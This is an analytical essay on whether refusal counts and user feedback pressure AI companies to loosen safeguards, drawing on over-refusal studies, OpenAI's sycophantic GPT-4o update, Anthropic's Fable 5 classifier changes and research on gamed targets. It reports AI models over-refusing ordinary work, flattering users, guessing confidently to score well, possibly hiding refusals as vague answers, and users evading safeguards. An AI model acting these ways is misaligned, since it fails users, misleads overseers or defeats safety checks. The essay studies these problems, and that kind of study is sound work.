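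Finally, nobody knows how closely these prompts resemble what people ask. Cui and colleagues deliberately generated borderline prompts because a random sample of natural ones produces very few refusals. That makes the benchmark good for finding mistakes but poor for estimating how often users encounter them. Anthropic allowed its chemical weapons classifier up to 5 percentage points more false positives on OR-Bench, but refusals on real traffic rose by only 0.38 points. That average can also hide larger increases for some users, since the classifier's false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions.

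## Can user feedback tell a justified refusal from a mistaken one?

Live traffic has no labels, so many teams rely on users' reactions. On their dashboards, they count a thumbs-down click, a retried request or an abandoned conversation as a sign that the service failed. These reactions alone don't show whether a refusal was justified, since a novelist who can't get a violent scene and a stalker who can't get someone's address may both click thumbs-down. They can still seem better than a status code because they come from the person who wanted the answer.

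Feedback can separate the two kinds of refusal only if people react to them differently. Suppose users of the writing tool click thumbs-down on 10% of all refusals. Its 4,500 justified refusals and 995 over-refusals then produce about 450 and 100 complaints, so 82% of the complaints are about correct decisions. If people were twice as likely to complain about an over-refusal, 69% of the complaints would still be about correct decisions. In general:

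odds that a disliked refusal was mistaken = odds for any refusal × (dislike rate for over-refusals / dislike rate for justified refusals)

The closer the ratio in brackets is to 1, the less a complaint reveals.

### When researchers know the user's intent

*Let Them Down Easy!* tested this with 480 paid participants in the United States. Each participant read neutral questions, each paired with a motive, and rated a chatbot's replies. One question asked for classic jokes, and the motive was either to compile a light-hearted coffee table book or to find jokes that could be used to offend particular groups.

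GPT-4o had written five replies to each question in advance: a direct refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a safer topic, a partial answer with only general information, and a full answer. The study counts all but the full answer as refusals. One group of participants saw a chatbot that was always right, answering people with benign motives and refusing those with malicious ones. The other group saw the reverse. Each person rated eight replies on seven-point scales, for a total of 3,840 evaluations.

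The researchers measured the influence of each factor with eta squared (η²), the share of the variation in ratings that the factor explains:

η² = variation explained by the factor / total variation

The type of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in ratings of how ethically appropriate a reply was (η² = 0.219), while the user's motive accounted for 0.04% (η² = 0.0004).

The figure for motive can't show that people ignored whether a refusal was justified. Suppose participants gave every correct decision a 7 and every wrong one a 1. If half the decisions for each motive were correct, the average rating would be 4 for both benign and malicious motives. Motive would then explain none of the variation in ratings, even though the participants had distinguished correct decisions from wrong ones perfectly.

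A better test is whether the reply suited the motive. An unsuitable reply lowered the ethical rating by 0.38 points (η² = 0.013). So people did notice whether a refusal was justified, but the type of reply explained about 17 times as much of the variation.

The results for satisfaction were similar. The table gives average scores out of 7, calculated from the study's regression results.

| Reply | Benign motive | Malicious motive |
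|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial answer | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Refusal with explanation | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Participants were about 0.7 points more satisfied with a direct refusal when it was justified than when it was not. *Let Them Down Easy!* reports that people reacted worse to justified refusals, but that conclusion comes from interpreting some of the regression's terms in isolation. The 0.7-point difference comes from adding up all the terms that apply to each case.

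That difference is small next to the three-point gap between fully answering a malicious request and flatly refusing it. A team that tried only to maximise satisfaction would answer everyone in full. Partial answers were the most popular kind of refusal, and they scored the same for both motives. This makes them a sensible choice when a model can't tell the user's motive, but their satisfaction scores can't show whether withholding the details was right.

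The participants were playing a role and lost nothing when the chatbot refused, so real users might react more strongly. The questions were also mild, such as how vaccines work, and the researchers screened every reply for harmful content. People might be much less satisfied with a chatbot that gave a malicious user dangerous instructions.

### How voters and AI judges rate refusals

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, provides evidence without role-play. Visitors enter their own prompts, read answers from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a classifier on them to find the refusals in the rest.

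Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, while refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live data, won 16%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons against ordinary answers.

Pasch then used OpenAI's moderation tool to check which of the refused prompts were clearly sensitive, and it flagged only 30% of the refused prompts. Many of the other refusals were probably mistaken, since those prompts included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

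| Prompt behind the ethical refusal | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% |

Refusals of flagged prompts lost votes somewhat less often. If we treat those refusals as justified, the ratio in the formula above is 55/43, or about 1.3. A lost vote therefore raises the chance that the prompt was unflagged only from 70% to 75%. Even this may overstate how well voters distinguish justified refusals from mistaken ones, because both models may refuse a plainly harmful prompt, which leaves the voter with no answer to prefer.

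Refusals of prompts about hate or illegal activity won 15–17% of the time, while refusals of violent prompts won 5%. Voters, like the novelist, may see less reason to refuse violent fiction. But the published rates for violent and sexual prompts are identical, as are those for two categories of illicit prompts, so the figures may contain a copying error.

Arena voters are volunteers and may not resemble a particular product's customers. They also judge answers to their own requests, so if an answer helps someone harass a neighbour, the neighbour doesn't get a vote. This problem would remain even with a representative sample of users.

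Some developers use AI models as judges instead of people. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had two models judge the Arena comparisons. The table shows how often each type of response won.

| Judge | Ordinary answers | Ethical refusals | Technical refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 36% | 8% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 31% | 27% |
| Llama 3 70B | 50% | 27% | 24% |

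The AI judges declared fewer ties than human voters, so responses won more often overall, but the increase was far larger for ethical refusals than for other responses. After adjusting for factors such as length, Pasch found that refusing on ethical grounds lowered a response's chance of winning by 32 percentage points with human voters, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. Technical refusals lowered it by about the same amount with GPT-4o as with human voters.

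Pasch calls this a "moderation bias" and suggests that safety training led the AI judges to favor ethical refusals, but doesn't say whether the judges or the voters are right. The judges may be giving proper weight to effects on people outside the conversation, or they may simply rate refusals highly, including mistaken ones. The comparison doesn't test which explanation is correct.

AI ratings of refusals can also differ from users' preferences. *Let Them Down Easy!* tested six models that score responses, including GPT-4o, and found that the models often ranked partial answers lowest among the refusals, whereas participants ranked them highest.

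### Retries and abandoned conversations

Most users never click a feedback button, so a team may look at what they do after a reply. Simply comparing users who were refused with users who got an answer is misleading, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the reply. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoided this problem by comparing people who sent the same prompt but got different responses, which can happen because a language model's responses vary. In one pair, both people asked for the same violent gangster's speech, and the person who was refused left while the other continued the conversation.

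Kireyev extended this approach to public chat logs and had enough data for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven, a refusal lowered the share of people who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

Adjusting for what people asked can greatly change the estimated effect of a refusal. For Koala-13B, an early open model, people were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only about 3 points less likely after this adjustment. A dashboard that used the raw gap would have overstated the abandonment due to refusals by a factor of about seven.

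Retries are just as ambiguous. In one group of GPT-3.5-turbo conversations, people seemed slightly more likely to continue after a refusal, though the difference could have been due to chance. Kireyev found that 41% of the follow-ups to refusals were empty messages, which made the model try again and often produced the content it had just refused. Of the follow-ups that contained text, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. About 17% used tactics typical of jailbreaks, compared with 5% after an answer.

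A retry could come from a novelist rewording a harmless request or from an attacker looking for a way around the safeguard. Both would count against the safeguard on a dashboard that records retries as failures, and as successes on one that scores longer conversations higher.

The effect also depends on the traffic. With GPT-4o, a refusal lowered continued use by 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 points in a sample with more risky prompts. People may be more willing to accept a refusal when they know their request is risky, but the two samples also contained different users.

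Kireyev's method measures how much a refusal reduces engagement, not whether the refusal was justified. It compares people who sent nearly the same prompt, so if the model should have refused that prompt, the person who stayed engaged may have received a harmful answer. Kireyev warns that a company could misuse the method to increase engagement by refusing fewer harmful requests.

### Training a model on complaints

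Besides tracking user feedback on dashboards, companies can train models on it, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks for a 2025 update to GPT-4o. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) show how this can affect refusals. They used people's reactions in WildChat conversations to train reward models, which score responses so that other models can learn from the scores.

Most reactions were uninformative. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers had a language model sort reactions by satisfaction and discarded those that remained unclear, which left about 186,000 examples rated from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The reward model then gives each response this score:

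R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

Here y is the user's rating and P is the probability the reward model assigns to it. The score is the expected rating, so a response that users would almost certainly reject scores close to 1. If people angrily reject correct refusals, the reward model learns to give those refusals low scores, and any model trained on the scores learns to avoid those refusals.

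Peng and colleagues noticed this problem and added a step called refusal validation, in which a language model checked the negative reactions for complaints about valid refusals. This step corrected only 572 examples, about 0.3% of the data. They then tested the smaller of their two reward models on pairs of responses, with and without the correction.

| Training data | Preferred the refusal to a sensitive prompt | Preferred the helpful answer to a normal prompt |
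|---|---|---|
| Without the correction | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| With the correction | 90.4% | 72.0% |

Guessing would score 50% in either column. Without the correction, the reward model did much worse than guessing on sensitive prompts because it usually scored the answer above the correct refusal. Correcting a few hundred labels fixed most of these errors. But its error rate on normal prompts rose from 3% to 28%, so a model trained on its scores might start to over-refuse. The average of the two columns rose from about 63% to 81%, which suggests the correction was worthwhile but far from sufficient.

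Users in this dataset supplied the complaints, but a language model had to classify which ones were fair. A company that wants to know whether its refusals are justified also needs an assessment that doesn't come from the user, such as an audit of the refusals against its policy.

### Where feedback is useful

Feedback is more reliable for comparing ways to word the same refusal. If a team shows each user one of two wordings at random, users' wish for an answer should affect both ratings equally, so any difference comes from the wording.

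Studies suggest that the wording of a refusal affects how users respond to it. Pasch found that among ethical refusals in the Arena data, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a 9-point higher win rate. Refusals that stayed closer to the subject of the prompt also did slightly better. In Kireyev's data for one version of GPT-4, short refusals reduced continued use by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. Neither study randomized the wording, so other differences between the refusals may explain part of these gaps.

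A refusal's tone may also affect how users react. Li and colleagues found that most models justify refusals on ethical grounds, often by calling the request wrong. They warn that this may make people feel shamed or provoked, though they didn't measure users' reactions. A company could test less judgmental wording without changing what its model declines.

But better wording has limits. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of 18 responses that included correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining the refusals helped when they were rare but not when they were frequent. In these refusals, the AI said it was unable to answer, not that the request was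 unsafe, so the result may not fully apply to safety refusals.

Feedback can also help a team find over-refusals if someone reviews the complaints. If the writing tool's users disliked both kinds of refusal equally, 550 complaints would include about 100 over-refusals, the same as 550 refusals picked at random. If users were twice as likely to dislike an over-refusal, the same number of complaints would include about 170. A sudden rise in complaints about one harmless subject, such as routine debugging after a classifier update, would be a stronger sign of over-refusal.

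Written complaints can also add facts missing from the prompt, such as who owns the code, though a reviewer would still have to check them.

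## Have product metrics changed safety decisions at AI companies?

There seems to be no public case of a team weakening a safeguard because refusals counted against a service level objective. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because an engineer can raise a classifier's threshold in minutes and a company has little reason to publish the change or the chart that prompted it. When OpenAI fixed its July 2026 rise in "invalid_prompt" errors, it didn't give a cause.

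Companies have published more about user ratings and complaints, which can put similar pressure on a safety team. In the clearest example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts, because the users who tried it liked it.

### OpenAI's flattering update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update rolled out in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025 made the model too agreeable. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI regarded this as a possible safety problem because some users might rely on the model emotionally or be in poor mental health.

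Part of the cause was how OpenAI trains its models. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each response, and the model learns to produce responses with higher combined scores. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT.

An invented example shows how an extra signal can change the result. Suppose a user plans to quit their job tomorrow and has no savings. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer wins if only the main signal counts. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the flattering answer wins narrowly:

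frank: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

flattering: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

OpenAI thinks something like this happened. Its early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Besides using the clicks, the update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

OpenAI then had several chances to catch the problem. Its automated tests generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared the results with the old model's. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so it was partly testing the model on feedback it had just trained the model to get. A good result showed that the training had worked but couldn't show whether users were better off.

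Some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its launch process had no test for it.

OpenAI relied on good metrics despite a few people's unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

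OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try certain models early, and announce even small updates.

This is good evidence that a leading AI company can put a product metric ahead of its staff's doubts. It supports the third link in the chain from refusal counts to harmful answers, in which a team acts on the number. The way the metric entered training is also relevant to refusals, because a reward model that Peng and colleagues trained on users' reactions usually scored answering a sensitive prompt higher than correctly refusing it, until the researchers corrected some of the labels.

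But the episode concerned flattery, and OpenAI doesn't report whether the updated model refused less. There was no refusal target, and nobody set out to relax a safeguard. OpenAI already had safety tests that could block a launch, mostly for direct harm by malicious users. An update that answered many more harmful requests would have had to pass those tests, but there was no equivalent test for flattery. The case therefore suggests that product metrics are most dangerous when no other test covers the behaviour they affect. Harmful compliance may go unmeasured in this way at a small company that watches its error rate and has no safety tests of its own.

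Such a company might also take longer to notice the problem. People complained about the flattering model within days, but someone who wanted a harmful answer and got one has no reason to complain.

Training can also improve a metric by making the behaviour it measures harder to detect. Suppose a company penalised a model for every reply that its monitor classified as a refusal. The model might learn to give vague answers instead of declining openly, and the refusal count would fall without users getting more help. A dashboard affects a model less directly, because the model changes only if people act on the data, and they may notice that the answers have become worse.

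### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's handling of Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a company changing its safeguards while users complained about over-refusal. Anthropic said that waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It chose to accept many mistaken blocks and launched on June 9, 2026 with classifiers that sent flagged requests to an older model, admitting that these safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". The wish to release early therefore led to more refusals, whereas the hypothesis about refusal counts is that commercial pressure leads to fewer.

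Anthropic's average of fewer than 5% of sessions affected understated the effect on people whose work fell in the blocked areas. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

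Researchers were angrier about the safeguards that weakened some answers without the user's knowledge. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, reported Anthropic's change of course on June 11, two days after the launch. In a post quoted in the Hacker News thread *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company said it expected more false positives for a while because visible safeguards are easier to work around.

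In the same post, Anthropic asked users to report mistaken blocks, for example by clicking thumbs-down on a fallback answer, and said these reports help it tune its classifiers. User feedback therefore influences a safeguard at Anthropic. The reports could make the classifiers more accurate if someone checks them against the policy. Without that check, a report from an attacker who was correctly blocked would count as much as one from a nurse who was blocked by mistake.

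### When the government objected

The next change made the safeguards stricter. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from accessing either model. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

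Anthropic didn't think the bypass was very dangerous. Its tests showed that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. But it worked with the government on the stricter classifier described earlier, which blocked the technique but also flagged ordinary coding more often. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Here a company accepted more over-refusals even though it knew they would frustrate users. A refusal count would have made the new classifier look like a mistake, but it leaves out the consequences of not having the classifier. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and everyone had to use another model. At the launch rate of at most 5% of sessions, it would take more than a year for fallbacks to affect as many sessions, if usage stayed constant. Even a company that cared only about keeping its service running would have had a strong reason to fix the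 safeguard.

### Did Anthropic make the safeguards more accurate or more lenient?

Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks three times. The table gives the main changes in 2026.

| Date | Change | Reported effect | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with broad classifiers | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | Wide safety margin |
| July 1 | New cyber classifier | Known bypass blocked over 99% of the time, more harmless coding flagged | Stricter |
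| August 7 | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | More accurate, with a narrower margin |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session | More accurate, with a looser policy |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | Not clear |

Anthropic presented the August change as an improvement, while the title of Constantin (2026), *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes it as a loosening. Both descriptions are fair, because the company retrained the classifier and also narrowed its safety margin. People could now get help with lab results or symptoms. The policy on riskier subjects stayed the same, so Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Opus 5.

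Narrowing the margin probably reduced safety somewhat. In June, Anthropic justified the wide margin on its cyber classifier by saying that "fewer genuinely harmful requests would be missed". By the same reasoning, a narrower margin in biology would let more of them through unless the better classifier made up the difference. Anthropic said the new classifier still "generally" triggered on harmful content, which is consistent with a small loss.

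Anthropic also changed what the 85% figure described. In August it was the drop in all biology-related fallbacks in the company's tests, but in September it was the drop in how often the safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two drops would be equal only if nearly all fallbacks had come from such requests or the other fallbacks had fallen equally fast. The September description makes the change sound more like a pure gain in accuracy.

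With Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed the policy as well as the classifier. The model's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the new permission to look for vulnerabilities in source code covers all users, as it already did for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the 60% drop came from the new permission and how much from the better classifier.

Part of the drop may also have just reversed the July increase. Anthropic measured the 60% against "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", probably the stricter version that had been flagging more ordinary coding. But according to the system card, Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, so the change was more than a return to the June level.

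There is more safety evidence for this release than for the August update. Anthropic tested the cyber safeguards itself, commissioned two outside organisations to test them and had the security company Gray Swan run automated attacks. It reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, the most serious class of bypass. That is reassuring about the worst attacks, but a classifier could pass this test and still miss more ordinary harmful requests than before.

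According to the system card, Mythos 5.1 without Fable's extra classifiers rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It also accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Safety instructions in Claude.ai's system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests. Developers who build on the model write their own system prompts, so their users may not get the same protection.

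One would expect this combination if pressure to refuse less had weakened a model, but Anthropic doesn't link the result to customer complaints. A new model differs from the last in many ways, and the change could be an accident of training. Still, a company should publish both kinds of error, because a customer who saw only the 60% drop in interventions wouldn't know that the underlying model had become slightly worse at handling harmful requests.

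*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research, which suggests the company didn't loosen its policy much this time. The drop could have come from a better classifier, a narrower margin or both.

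Multiplying the reductions puts biology blocks at about 9% of their level at launch (0.15 × 0.6) and cyber blocks at about 16% of their level before September (0.4 × 0.4). These figures are rough because Anthropic measured different products and counted interventions per session in one case and blocks in the other. Still, a customer who last tried Fable in July would probably find it much less restrictive now.

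### Did complaints cause the changes?

Customer complaints mattered in Anthropic's release of Fable 5.1, which the company presented as a response to feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the safeguard changes as an answer to a major criticism from developers. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguard interventions. Keeping customers was especially valuable because investors widely expected Anthropic to file for a stock market listing that month.

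However, Anthropic was already planning to reduce false positives before most of these complaints. It promised to do so when it launched Fable 5, and Axios notes that in June it had described its approach as starting conservatively and improving over time. The complaints may have affected how fast it moved and which areas it dealt with first. None of Anthropic's announcements from June to September mentions a target for the number of blocks, and nothing suggests that an error budget forced it to make the changes.

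The case supports a weaker claim than the one about reliability targets. Pressure from users can help persuade a company to block less, and the company can meet much of that demand by making its classifiers more accurate. In September, Anthropic also met some of the demand by permitting more. It announced this as a deliberate policy decision and could defend it on the grounds that finding flaws helps people fix them. An engineer who quietly raised a threshold to end a release freeze would not have justified the change to anyone.

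A fall in block counts is also weak evidence that users are better served, because the count falls if people whose requests keep getting blocked take their work elsewhere, even when the safeguard hasn't changed. Perla's users were considering this, and the engineer behind the techtipsy post did it. Anthropic could rule out departing users as the explanation by running the old and new safeguards on the same set of requests.

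The techtipsy incident, in which Claude found a flaw but the safeguards blocked the fix, came after all three reductions. techtipsy adds that this wasn't the first such block, and that the older model offered as a substitute also tends to resist. One angry post can't show how often this still happens. But blocking a repair after allowing the search for the flaw protects nobody, so Anthropic could remove at least some of the remaining blocks without making the model more dangerous.

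## What does research on performance targets predict?

AI companies have published too little to settle whether a refusal target would weaken their safeguards, but schools, hospitals and factories have used targets for much longer. Research on those targets suggests that a target usually improves the number it applies to. Harm is most likely when people can meet the target by neglecting something important that nobody measures well.

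### One worker, two jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests measured poorly. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can be better even when some of the work can be measured well and people respond strongly to bonuses.

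Their theory applies to an engineer at the writing tool who has two jobs: reducing refusals, and finding and fixing harmful answers. The company counts refusals every day but rarely checks for harmful answers. In the simplest version of the theory, an hour of work is equally tiring whichever job it goes to. The engineer keeps working on each job until the reward for a little more effort equals its cost:

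α₁ = C′(t₁ + t₂) and α₂ = C′(t₁ + t₂)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the effort spent on refusals and on harmful answers, α₁ and α₂ are the rewards for a little more of each, and C′ is the burden on the engineer of working a little more. Both equations can hold only if the two rewards are equal. The company can't reward what it doesn't measure, so α₂ is zero. Any positive α₁ then draws all the engineer's effort to refusals. A company that wants both jobs done should set α₁ to zero as well and pay a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as their employer asks.

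In a more general version, working on one job can make the other harder or easier. The best reward for reducing refusals then depends on this quantity:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are how much the company gains from a little more effort on the first and second jobs. C₁₂ is how much effort on one job raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much effort on the second job raises the cost of further effort on that same job.

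Suppose effort on harmful answers is worth five times as much as effort on refusals, so B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 5. If the jobs compete and the ratio in brackets is 0.5, the result is −1.5. A negative reward would pay the engineer for extra refusals, which take no effort to produce, so the company's best choice is to offer no reward. If the jobs help each other and the ratio is −0.5, the result is 3.5, and rewarding the engineer for fewer refusals makes sense.

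With AI safeguards, reducing mistaken refusals and stopping attacks sometimes help each other and sometimes compete for time. Anthropic's move to a single classifier reduced both refusals and vulnerabilities. But an engineer who spends the week tracing complaints about mistaken refusals has less time to look for attacks that get through.

Besides diverting effort, a refusal target can do harm more directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for actions that improve the measured result without doing what the employer wants, such as manipulating accounts. If retraining the safeguard, raising its threshold and relabelling refusals all earn the same reward, a team that cares only about the reward will choose the easiest, which is unlikely to be retraining.

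This prediction holds only under certain conditions. If nothing happens when a team misses its target, α₁ is close to zero and the engineer has little reason to neglect anything. If the company measures harmful answers well, as Anthropic tries to do by paying people to attack its classifiers, it can reward both jobs. Engineers may also care about safety for its own sake. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers would teach some higher-level skills without extra pay, but a bonus for test scores could still draw effort away from those skills.

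The way companies pay people fits the theory. Fast-food franchise owners keep at least 90% of sales revenue after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit. A manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the restaurant's long-term value, whereas a franchise owner would bear the loss. But this evidence shows only that employers avoid strong rewards in such jobs, not what would happen if they used them. An AI company might likewise foresee the problem and never set a refusal target, which could be one reason no public case has appeared.

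Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. An AI company could make one team responsible for server failures and another for the safeguard. But the first team would still have a reason to press the second to loosen the safeguard if the first team's error rate included refusals.

### When "I don't know" scores zero

Scoring can also encourage a language model to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with no idea of someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so a guess has an expected score of about 0.003, compared with zero for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers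 checked gave no credit for "I don't know".

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about this research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The last column shows how the models would score if the test deducted a point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
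| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |

The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than the newer model but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting only 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put the newer model ahead.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

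p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty for a wrong answer is nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose one point on average by answering, while one with a 95% chance would gain half a point.

Models respond to such changes when developers build them into training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, by giving full marks for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. On one test, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%, though it got somewhat fewer questions right overall. This scoring rule has the opposite flaw, since a model that never answered would also get full marks. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language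 Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" could reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

A dashboard that counts every refusal as a failure creates a stronger incentive to answer than these benchmarks do. On a benchmark, a wrong answer scores no better than "I don't know", but on the dashboard, a harmful answer counts as a full success. Answering always scores 1 and refusing always scores 0, so the best policy is to answer everything. Suppose the company instead deducted k points for each harmful answer. If q is the chance that a request is harmful, the expected score for answering becomes:

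(1 − q) − kq

Answering is then better than refusing only when q is below 1/(1 + k). With a penalty of 99 points, the service should refuse any request that has more than a 1% chance of being harmful.

The comparison is limited because a model that says "I don't know" lacks the information, while one that refuses a harmful request may be able to answer it. As models gain knowledge, they can say "I don't know" less often and also make fewer mistakes. But a more capable model should still refuse to help a stalker find their victim, since its help would be more dangerous than a less capable model's.

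Harmful answers are also harder to penalise. Live traffic has no answer key, unlike a benchmark, so the company would have to find the harmful answers before it could deduct points. If every harmful answer carried the same penalty, a mildly offensive joke would count as much as instructions for a weapon. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't distinguish between small and large errors, a limitation that matters more for safety than for trivia questions.

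### Targets in English hospitals

In the 1980s, the British government tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. The economist Charles Goodhart drew a general lesson from its failure. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes this lesson, known as Goodhart's law, which is that a statistical pattern will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's simpler version, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Under Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, using a number to make decisions can also distort the activity it is meant to track.

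Refusal counts could easily follow this pattern. A low count may indicate an accurate classifier before anyone sets a target, but once a team is under pressure to lower the count, it may just as easily indicate a lenient one.

Bevan and Hood studied what happened when the English National Health Service relied heavily on targets. From 2001, the government gave a star rating to each NHS trust, a local organisation that runs hospitals or other services. The rating combined about 50 measures but emphasised a few key targets, including several for waiting times. The government published the results, and managers of poorly performing trusts risked losing their jobs.

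Reported waiting times in England fell. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but by spring 2004 only 5.3% did, even though more people were using them. By March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, which didn't use star ratings. England's improvement is therefore unlikely to have been part of a wider trend. In a comment reproduced by LSE, the writer Nicholas Timmins says there is "no doubt" that the approach worked in England by focusing managers on waiting times.

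Some of the reported improvement wasn't real, though. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" some slower times to bring them under the limit. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% of patients leaving emergency departments within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had.

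Some hospitals met a four-hour target for emergency care by leaving patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within that time. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

A refusal target could go wrong in similar ways. A team could relabel refusals, which would change only the record, as correcting ambulance times did. It could also loosen its classifier, and then, as at the eye clinic, the harm would fall on people the target leaves out.

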